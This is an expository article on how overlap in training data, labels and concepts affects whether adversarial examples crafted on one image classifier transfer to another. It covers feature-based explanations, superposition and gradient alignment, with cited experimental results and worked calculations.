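# How overlap between training data affects the transfer of adversarial examples between models

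## Transfer attacks and the kinds of data overlap

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known case in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After an attacker adds noise so faint that the picture looks the same to a person, the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

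The added noise is called the perturbation. An attacker who could change the picture at will could simply paste in a gibbon, so researchers set a limit on the size of the change, the perturbation budget ε. The usual limit applies to the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, and programs commonly divide these by 255 before a network processes them. With a budget of 16/255, the attacker can raise or lower each number by up to 16, about 6% of the range. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these numbers, and the attacker can change all of them at once.

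The budget of 16 goes back at least to a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference, described by Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The organisers chose budgets from 4 to 16, according to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the paper behind the winning attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, still give 16/255 as common practice. Some studies allow far larger budgets, which makes their success rates hard to compare with the rest. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, used 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times as much as 16/255.

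To find a perturbation within the budget, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent or a close variant. A classifier f has a loss L, a number that grows as its prediction gets further from the true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each number in the image, the direction of change that would raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

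$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\right)$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255, so a number that moves in the same direction each time ends exactly ε from its original value. This is an output-layer attack because the loss depends on the final class scores. A feature-space attack instead works on the representations in the network's middle layers, on the intuition that different networks have more in common there.

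Either way the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, and companies rarely release them. A transfer attack avoids this problem by using a second model, called the surrogate, whose weights the attacker has. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and then submits the altered image to the target model, whose weights and gradients the attacker cannot see. If the target model also misclassifies the image, the example has transferred. Many papers call the surrogate the whitebox or source model, and the target the blackbox or victim model.

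An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label. The error rate is the share of attacked images, all classified correctly beforehand, that the model gets wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and targeted success is the share of images that receive exactly that label. Targeted attacks are much harder. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used the network ResNet-152 to craft adversarial versions of 100 images, and another network, VGG-16, misclassified 81% of them. When they aimed for particular labels with attacks on a single surrogate model, the chosen label almost never transferred.

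### From disjoint halves to one shared benchmark

Liu and colleagues credit the first study of transfer to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, whose *Intriguing properties of neural networks* appeared in 2013. That study already varied the training data by splitting the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves with no image in common. Szegedy and colleagues trained network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, on the first half. They trained network C, with the same architecture as A, on the second half. They then used each network to make adversarial examples from test images and tested all three networks on them.

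The attack searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the surrogate model. The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second round used the same perturbations, enlarged to 0.1.

| Images attacked on | Error of A (first half) | Error of B (first half) | Error of C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, smallest perturbation | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
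| B, smallest perturbation | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C, smallest perturbation | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations only just carry an image over the surrogate model's own decision boundary, and few of them transfer, so the enlarged ones are more informative. Enlarged attacks from A fooled B, which had the same training images but different layers, 98% of the time. They fooled C, which had the same layers but different images, 43% of the time. Transfer therefore fell by more than half when the training images changed, but it stayed far above the effect of random noise. The size of these differences is uncertain. Attacks from C fooled A 27% of the time and B 50% of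 the time, although C shared no training images with either, so gaps of twenty points can arise between networks this small without any difference in overlap.

Later work at first kept the training data separate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) measured transfer between models trained on different subsets of a dataset. This changed when researchers moved to large images. To study ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Liu and colleagues downloaded five networks already trained on it. This was a sensible way to compare architectures (the layouts of layers and connections), and it saved them from training the networks themselves, but it fixed the overlap in training data at its maximum. The 2017 contest also supplied ImageNet-compatible images, and a set of 1,000 of them remains a standard test.

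Published studies of transfer attacks vary little in how much training data the models share. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, list 18 attacks and mark only two as evaluated without shared training data, including the one by Szegedy and colleagues. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks and found that complete overlap was the most explored setting for attackers who cannot query the target model. They found no attacks for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target model's, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

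Richards and colleagues object that the standard setup makes little sense because it assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the target model but has its exact training set. They point out that companies often publish what type of model they use but rarely publish their labelled data. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) raised the same objection in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* and went on to test models with partly different classes.

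### Four meanings of overlap

Once the two models no longer share everything, "overlap" can mean at least four things.

Sample overlap is the fraction of individual training examples that both models had. Richards and colleagues define it, for a surrogate training set D_S and a target training set D_T, as

$$\frac{|D_S \cap D_T|}{\max(|D_S|, |D_T|)}$$

If two models are each trained on 30,000 images and share 15,000 of them, their sample overlap is one half. The denominator matters when the training sets differ in size. If a surrogate model is trained on 60,000 images that include all 30,000 of the target model's, sample overlap is also one half, even though the attacker has every image used to train the target model. An example here means the image alone, regardless of its label. Two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart count as different examples.

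Distribution overlap concerns the processes that produced the two sets. Let p_S and p_T be the probability densities over images from which the two training sets come. Their overlap is the area under the lower of the two curves:

$$\int \min(p_S(x), p_T(x))\,dx = 1 - TV(p_S, p_T)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is half the integral of |p_S − p_T|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images. The equation follows from min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2. Since each density integrates to 1, integrating this identity with a = p_S and b = p_T gives (1 + 1 − 2TV)/2 = 1 − TV. The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they put all their probability on disjoint sets of images.

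The definition is exact, but nobody can evaluate it for photographs because the densities are unknown. One can still bound the overlap by training a classifier on an equal mix of images from the two sources to tell which source each came from. The best possible classifier has an error rate of half the distribution overlap, so if a classifier errs on 10% of new images from the same mix, the overlap is at most 20%. But if one collection used a different image compression, a classifier might separate the two perfectly, and the overlap would be close to zero for two sets of pictures that any person would call the same. Researchers mostly use rough grades instead. Suya and colleagues use none, partial and complete, and they grade distributions rather than datasets because they regard the distribution as more fundamental. In the threat model of *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), the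 attacker's data ideally comes from the same distribution as the target model's, but it need not contain the same examples.

Label overlap is the fraction of output classes that both models have. With Y_S and Y_T for the two sets of classes, the matching formula is

$$\frac{|Y_S \cap Y_T|}{\max(|Y_S|, |Y_T|)}$$

Two models with 15 classes each, ten of them shared, have a label overlap of two thirds. The problem with unequal sizes is worse here. If all the classes of a 15-class model occur among another model's 1,000, the label overlap is 1.5% whichever model the attacker holds. But an attacker who uses the large model as the surrogate can aim at every class of the target model, while the small model lacks 985 of the target's classes. Richards and colleagues note that antivirus products sort malware into very different and constantly changing sets of families, so an attacker may not know which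 case applies.

Concept overlap is how closely the classes of the two models are related in content, even when they have no class in common. A model of cat breeds and a model of wild cats share no label, but their classes are more closely related to each other than to those of a model of kitchen tools. There is no agreed measure of concept overlap. One could count steps in a taxonomy such as WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, but this places a dolphin closer to a cow than to a shark, which is the wrong order for a network that works from shapes and colours. One could instead run one model on images of the other model's classes and see whether it sorts them consistently. This tracks appearance better but is partly circular, because the measure already includes some of the similarity between models that it is supposed to explain.

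### Cases in which they come apart

The halves of MNIST are the cleanest case, because networks A and C had no sample overlap but shared the same distribution and ten labels. Models trained on different samples from the same distribution can still resemble each other. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows two logistic regressions, which are very simple classifiers, trained on different subsets of MNIST to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They learned similar weights, and so have similar adversarial examples. If each subset is large enough to show what distinguishes a 3 from a 7, it may matter little which examples of them it contains.

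The same collection of portraits can be labeled twice, once with each person's name and once with their facial expression. Models trained on these two tasks would have a sample overlap of 1, a distribution overlap of 1 and a label overlap of 0. Suya and colleagues allow for such cases by separating the overlap in images from the overlap in labels. It is not obvious whether an attack should transfer between these models. They train on the same images, but identifying a person depends on features that stay constant when the expression changes, while recognizing the expression depends on the features that change.

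Conversely, two datasets can share labels but few or no samples when two groups collect their own pictures for the same class names. Jalwana and colleagues used a program to download about two million images from Flickr, Google and similar services by searching for ImageNet's class names. Their collection and ImageNet have complete label overlap, at least by name. Sample overlap should be near zero, though a few pictures may recur because ImageNet's also came from the web. Distribution overlap is somewhere in between, at an unknown level. For the classes in their experiments, Jalwana and colleagues removed about a quarter of the data by hand as irrelevant, which gives some idea of how often an unedited web search returns pictures that don't match its keyword. Classes with the same name can even have completely different contents. For example, Inkawhich and colleagues built two "bird" classes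 with no species in common, one with jays and magpies and the other with robins and chickadees.

### The claim in a weak and a strong form

According to Richards and colleagues, machine learning researchers commonly think that an attack succeeds more often when the two models' data are more similar. The usual explanation is that models trained on similar data come to rely on the same exploitable features, which are patterns in the input that a small perturbation can change. Richards and colleagues' experiments supported the claim on some datasets and contradicted it on others, so it needs to be stated more carefully.

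The weak form of the claim is that less overlap lowers transfer, other things equal, including the architectures, the attack, the budget, the amount of training data and the difficulty of the two tasks. This can be true of one kind of overlap and false of another, and an experiment that changes two kinds at once cannot separate their effects. The result on MNIST supports the weak form for sample overlap, at least for small networks with 30,000 training images each.

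The strong form is the much larger claim that overlap is the main determinant of transfer. If so, one could predict most of the result from how much training data two models share, and the choice of architecture or attack would make only a small adjustment to the prediction. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, basic iterative attacks on a ResNet-50 surrogate model produced an error rate of 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on ViT, which has a quite different design, although all three models classify ImageNet images. Adding momentum to the attack raised the error rate on VGG-16 to 57.9% with the same surrogate. For the strong form to be right, changes in overlap would have to affect transfer more than differences like these.

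## The shared-feature argument, premise by premise

The usual explanation for the claim, that similar data lead models to the same exploitable features, has four steps:

1. Models rely on predictive features that a small perturbation can change.
2. The training data and labels determine which features a model learns.
3. An attack transfers to the extent that it changes features the target model also uses.
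4. Two models whose data overlap less have fewer such features in common.

If all four steps hold, transfer falls as overlap falls. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) use shared features to explain transfer between models with no class in common. Good experimental evidence supports step 1, and step 3 with some amendments. Step 2 holds only under certain conditions, and step 4 is mostly an inference.

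### Features that a small change can flip

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave step 1 an exact form. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or something no person would notice. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it correlates with the label:

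$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker can make within the set Δ(x) of allowed perturbations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.2 with the label, and an allowed perturbation can push it 0.3 in the wrong direction on every image. The worst-case correlation is then −0.1, so the feature helps classify ordinary images but tends to indicate the wrong label on attacked ones. Ordinary training rewards any correlation with the label, robust or not, so it doesn't discourage a model from using such features.

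To show that real models use them, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then attacked every training image to make the network assign it to another class. They limited the L2 norm of each alteration, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, that changes each number by about 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. They gave each altered image the label the attack had aimed at, so a picture that any person would call a dog might be labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

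One version of the experiment used random new labels, and the other moved every class to the next one in the list, so that all dogs were labeled as frogs. The researchers repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
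| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the new network had learned something true about frogs from pictures of dogs. The perturbation was the only thing in those pictures related to frogs.

The version with random labels is flawed because an attack that targets the label "frog" can add a faint trace of a robust frog feature, which a network can learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to this leak. The version with shifted labels avoids the problem because it consistently pairs the robust features of a dog with the label "frog", so a network that relied on them would call real dogs frogs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on this version gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted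 label to 16.2%, so it relied more on the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with a network trained to resist attacks, which therefore used few non-robust features. A new network trained on those images gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%.

The researchers also used these images to test transfer. They trained five architectures on the shifted-label set they had made with the ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. The architectures that scored higher, and so had learned more from the perturbations, were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. The same was true for targeted attacks. Five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture might score high on both measures because its layers resemble ResNet-50's. Still, the result is what we would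 expect from step 3, that a perturbation transfers when the second model can use the pattern in it.

### Attacks that do not transfer at all

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an adversarial example need not contain any useful feature. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, f. Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same images from different random starting weights, and then searched for perturbations that minimised

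$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct one. Nakkiran then tested the resulting perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the search, and repeated the shifted-label experiment with them.

| Attack on f | Fools f | Fools the new network | Retrained network: correct label | Retrained network: shifted label |
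|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The rates for fooling a network measure targeted success. The surrogate and the new network had the same architecture, training images and labels, yet fewer than 2% of the examples transferred, so complete overlap doesn't guarantee transfer. This result doesn't undermine the claim that less overlap lowers transfer, because an attacker who wants transfer would not use this method. It does show that two models can each be easy to fool even when the same perturbation rarely fools both.

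The last two columns support step 3, because the retrained network learned nothing about the correct classes from the perturbations that did not transfer. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that Nakkiran's examples fall on the same trend line as their five architectures, and that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features. However, Nakkiran's results for the ordinary attack are less favourable to them. With the L-infinity budget, the retrained network learned the shifted labels better than the correct ones, so the preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found depends on the details of the attack.

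Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is so broad that every dataset has them. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that agrees with it on every natural image and differs only on altered ones. Engstrom and colleagues accept that a more precise definition is needed, but point out that their experiments show more than the definition requires. The case for step 1 therefore depends on the experiments with relabelled images.

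A second construction by Nakkiran is relevant to sample overlap. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising wrong labels. Such weaknesses depend on which examples a model was trained on. If they transfer at all, they should transfer better between models that share those examples, but Nakkiran did not test this.

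### How far the data determine the features

The definition of usefulness already gives some support to step 2. Usefulness depends on the correlation between the label y and f(x), averaged over the data distribution, so changing the labels or the distribution can make a useful feature useless.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the influence of the data by rewriting the training images. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until it produced the same response as the original in the last hidden layer of an attack-resistant network. The new images contained mainly the features that this network used. They then trained a new network on these images without any defence. It classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original images classified only 4.5% correctly under the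 same attack. Since the training procedure was the same, the change in the images produced the change in the features.

The two logistic regressions in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* showed that two models can learn the same features from different images. Ilyas and colleagues generalise this, arguing that non-robust features are properties of the data distribution, so models trained on independent samples from it are likely to use similar ones. If they are right, distribution overlap should matter much more for transfer than sample overlap.

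In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) give a counterexample to the claim that data determine features. They trained two simple classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The linear one added up the pixels with fixed weights, and the quadratic one could also multiply pairs of pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but no weighted sum of them could.

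After retraining, the quadratic model relied on the two pixels and the linear model ignored them. Changing the signs at the centre fooled the quadratic model and an ordinary attack fooled the linear model, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. The two models had the same images and labels throughout. This result shows that the data determine the features only for models that can learn the same things from them. It doesn't show that the problem is common, because the dataset is artificial and two deep networks could both learn to use a product of two pixels.

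The training objective also matters. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), the non-robust features that help a network trained on labels are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as contrastive learning, where a network learns without labels to recognise altered copies of the same picture. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives. This counts against the idea that the images alone determine which features a network learns. It fits step 2 better if the labels also help determine them, because networks trained without labels have no reason to prefer features that predict the labels.

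Chance also affects transfer. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 100 target models on MNIST that differed from the surrogate, and from each other, only in their random starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images and recorded what share of the target models each example fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same image and 0.18 among all examples, so success depended far more on which image they attacked than on which perturbation they used. A study of overlap should therefore attack the same images at every level of overlap. Otherwise, a difference between images could look like an effect of the training data.

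### Features that interfere with each other

A more recent account explains why the same data sometimes lead to the same weaknesses and sometimes don't. It starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has room to keep apart. A layer with d numbers has space for only d directions at right angles to each other. To store more than d features, a network has to use directions that are not at right angles, and then features affect one another. If the layer's state is h, and feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, reading off feature j gives

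$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The interference in the reading of feature j is the sum of the other features' strengths, each multiplied by that feature's inner product with j. On ordinary images most strengths are zero and the sum is small. An attacker can raise many unrelated features slightly so that their effects add up. If 50 features each have an inner product of 0.1 with feature j, raising each by 0.2 changes the reading of j by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

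*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. It also proposed that these examples may transfer because different networks arrange their features in similar ways, which could happen if correlations in the data strongly influence the arrangement.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small linear networks. The task is to name the class with the most evidence in the input. The network compresses the input with a matrix W_e into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then reads off class k along a direction w_k. For a fixed L2 budget, the perturbation that best moves an input from class j to class k is

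$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The perturbations that projected gradient descent found were almost the same as this formula's, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied how often the evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that started from different random weights.

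| Training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Inputs occur independently | 5% ± 5 |
| Inputs occur in pairs | 33% ± 18 |
| Each class tends to occur with its neighbours in a fixed cycle | 98% ± 11 |

Networks arrange features to avoid interference between those that often occur together. If the inputs are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and the random starting weights determine which one a network learns. If the inputs follow a cycle, nearly every network learns the same arrangement, up to a rotation. The rotation doesn't affect the attack, which depends only on inner products, because rotating all the directions by a matrix Q leaves those products unchanged: (Qvᵢ)ᵀ(Qw) = vᵢᵀQᵀQw = vᵢᵀw.

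In each row of the table, the two networks were trained on the same distribution and classes, yet transfer ranged from 5% to 98%. The data therefore determine the features, as step 2 claims, only to the extent that they rule out other arrangements. Natural images seem to rule out many of them. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four image datasets from different starting weights and found that the patterns of interference between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99. This is indirect evidence about transfer, because two networks can agree on how classes relate and still respond differently to the same change in pixels.

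The account also doesn't explain all attacks. In the small networks, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when every class had its own dimension. But they conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a layer's activity into individual features, on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the last stage of the network, an attacked image activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for a clean one, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing that a network can learn about frogs from attacked images of dogs because the perturbation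 mixes many useful features that interfere with "frog". But they cannot control the amount of superposition in a real network, so they cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

If they are right, step 3 is incomplete. Two models could use exactly the same features but pack them differently, so the effects of an attack might add up to a large change in the first model but cancel out in the second.

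### From less overlap to fewer shared features

Models can also share a feature but associate it with different classes. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, divided successful transfers by whether the target model predicted the same wrong class as the surrogate or a different one. The same mistake was more common, but different mistakes occurred even between similar models and at every perturbation size. Waseda and colleagues attribute the different mistakes to non-robust features that both models respond to but use differently. Shared features may therefore be enough for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack also needs both models to associate those features with the same class. Targeted success should then fall faster than the error rate as label overlap declines.

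How many features two models share also depends on the surrogate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. It found that surrogates trained to resist attacks produced adversarial examples that transferred better to ordinary networks of several architectures, but that training against still larger perturbations made transfer worse again. An attacker can therefore increase the number of shared features somewhat by choosing a different surrogate, even if the training data stays the same.

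Step 4 therefore has no direct evidence. Ilyas, Nakkiran, Tramèr, Stevinson and their colleagues tested transfer between pairs of models that were both trained on the same distribution with the same classes. Their results show that transfer depends on shared features, but not that models with less data in common share fewer of them. Edges, textures and patches of colour occur in almost any collection of photographs, so models trained on quite different collections might learn to rely on the same ones.

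The argument predicts that some kinds of overlap matter more than others. Sample overlap should have a small effect, apart from memorised errors, because replacing examples with others from the same distribution leaves the correlation between each feature and the label unchanged. Changing the labels can remove a correlation completely, as when portraits are labelled by expression instead of by name. Concept overlap should matter because related classes differ from other classes in similar ways, even when they have different names.

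Even if less overlap means fewer shared features, transfer need not fall in proportion. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many orthogonal perturbations could fool a surrogate trained on MNIST, and how many of these also fooled a second network. Between two fully connected networks, an average of 24.87 of 44.28 directions transferred (56%). Between two convolutional networks, an average of 2.24 of 15.18 did (15%). Yet random combinations of the fifteen or so directions that fooled the convolutional surrogate still fooled the second network 63% of the time. The perturbations could have an L2 norm of up to 5, which is large for 784-pixel images.

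### A worked example

A toy calculation shows how the budget and the number of shared features interact. Suppose a model adds up 100 independent features, each with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, and answers correctly when the sum is positive. The sum has mean 100 × 0.2 = 20 and standard deviation √100 = 10. The model therefore errs when the sum falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, which happens 2.3% of the time.

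The attacker has a surrogate that also uses 100 features, and can shift each of them by 0.3 towards the wrong answer. If the target model shares m of these features, its sum falls by 0.3m on average. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the target model errs is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.3m - 20}{10}\right)$$

This gives 84% if the models share all their features, 31% if they share half, and 2.3% if they share none. The last figure is just the model's ordinary error. A larger budget allows a larger shift:

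| Shared features | Error with a shift of 0.3 | Error with a shift of 0.6 | Error with a shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 25 | 10.6% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| 50 | 30.9% | 84.1% | over 99.9% |
| 75 | 59.9% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 84.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only the product of the shift and the number of shared features affects the result, so an attacker who loses half the shared features can make up for it by doubling the shift. Losing half lowers the error by 53 points when the shift is 0.3, by 16 points when it is 0.6, and by almost nothing when it is 1.2. Overlap therefore matters less as the shift grows, unless the models share no features, in which case increasing the shift doesn't help.

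The effect of overlap is also small when perturbations are very small, because the target model then rarely errs even if it shares every feature. With a shift of 0.1, it errs 16% of the time if all features are shared and 7% if half are. The experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on halves of MNIST seems to fall in this lower range. When they enlarged the perturbations made on network A, the gap between the network trained on the same images and the one trained on different images grew from 20 points to 55.

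The direction of the attack can matter too. Suppose one model uses 100 features and another uses only 50 of them. With a shift of 0.3, an attack from the larger model lowers the smaller model's sum by 15. That sum has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 7.1, so the attack causes an error 76% of the time. An attack from the smaller model also lowers the larger model's sum by 15, but that sum has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so the attack causes an error only 31% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar case as a thought experiment. If two models use separate parts of the input, an attack made on one should not fool the other, but an attack made on a third model that uses the whole input should fool both.

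Real features are not independent, and models do not give them equal weight. A real perturbation can also shift a feature that only the target model uses, so a transfer rate above zero doesn't prove that two models have features in common. Measurements do support the point about the budget, though. For neural networks on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack had to move an image an average L2 distance of 1.64 to cross the surrogate's decision boundary. The second network's boundary was only about 0.32 nearer or further along the same line. Since the budget was 5, most attacks went well past both boundaries. The unusually large budget that Richards and colleagues used could likewise hide an effect of overlap that would be visible at 16/255.

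## Gradient alignment as a measure of what two models share

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two networks' losses with respect to the same image. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If they point in similar directions, a small perturbation that harms one network should harm the other. Researchers use this measure because they have no list of the features that a trained network uses, so they cannot count how many features two networks share.

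### The first-order formula

Demontis, Melis and colleagues worked out how alignment affects transfer in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image x, and g the gradient of the target model's loss ℓ at the same image. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss is roughly linear:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top g$$

The attacker doesn't know g and so maximises δᵀĝ. With an L2 budget of ε, the best choice is to go the full distance along the surrogate's gradient, δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. The target's loss then rises by

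$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g}^\top g}{\|\hat{g}\|} = \epsilon\,\|g\|\,\cos(\hat{g}, g)$$

A direct attack, which uses the target's own gradient, has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the direct attack's effect that a transfer attack achieves. If it is 0.25, the attacker needs a perturbation four times as large to raise the loss by the same amount.

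With an L-infinity budget, the attacker moves every number in the image by ε in the direction of the sign of ĝ. The fraction is then

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

If the two gradients agree in sign on components that make up 60% of the target gradient's total absolute value, and disagree on the other 40%, the transfer attack achieves 20% of the direct attack's effect.

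The toy models of the previous section follow the L2 formula exactly. Two models that each add up 100 features and share m of them have gradients with a cosine of m/100. Shifting 100 features by 0.3 each is a perturbation of norm 3, and the gradient of the sum has norm 10, so the sum should fall by 3 × 10 × m/100 = 0.3m, as it did. For the pair with 100 and 50 features, the cosine is 0.71 whichever model is the target, but the attack worked far more often against the smaller model because its sum started closer to zero. Alignment helps predict how far an attack moves the target model's output, but the label changes only if that shift exceeds the target's margin.

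Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient appears in the formula. Retraining the surrogate on different data while keeping the same target can therefore affect transfer, to first order, only by changing the cosine. Retraining the target can also change ‖g‖, which makes the target easier or harder to attack from any surrogate. An experiment that trains a new target for each level of overlap therefore can't separate these two effects unless it also reports how vulnerable each target is to direct attacks.

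The gradient norm needs careful interpretation, because multiplying all of a model's class scores by a positive constant changes its loss gradient but not its predicted labels. Demontis and colleagues compare norms only between models trained with the same algorithm. Their weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of their classifiers but was not the most vulnerable.

### Separately drawn training sets

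Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others from the same distribution, so the two shared no samples. They used several types of classifier, each with weak and strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely. For each pair, they divided the target's error under the transferred attack by its error under a direct attack. With perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 1, the correlation between this ratio and gradient alignment was 0.91. On Drebin, a collection of Android apps, the attacker disguised malware by adding up to five features, and the correlation was 0.69.

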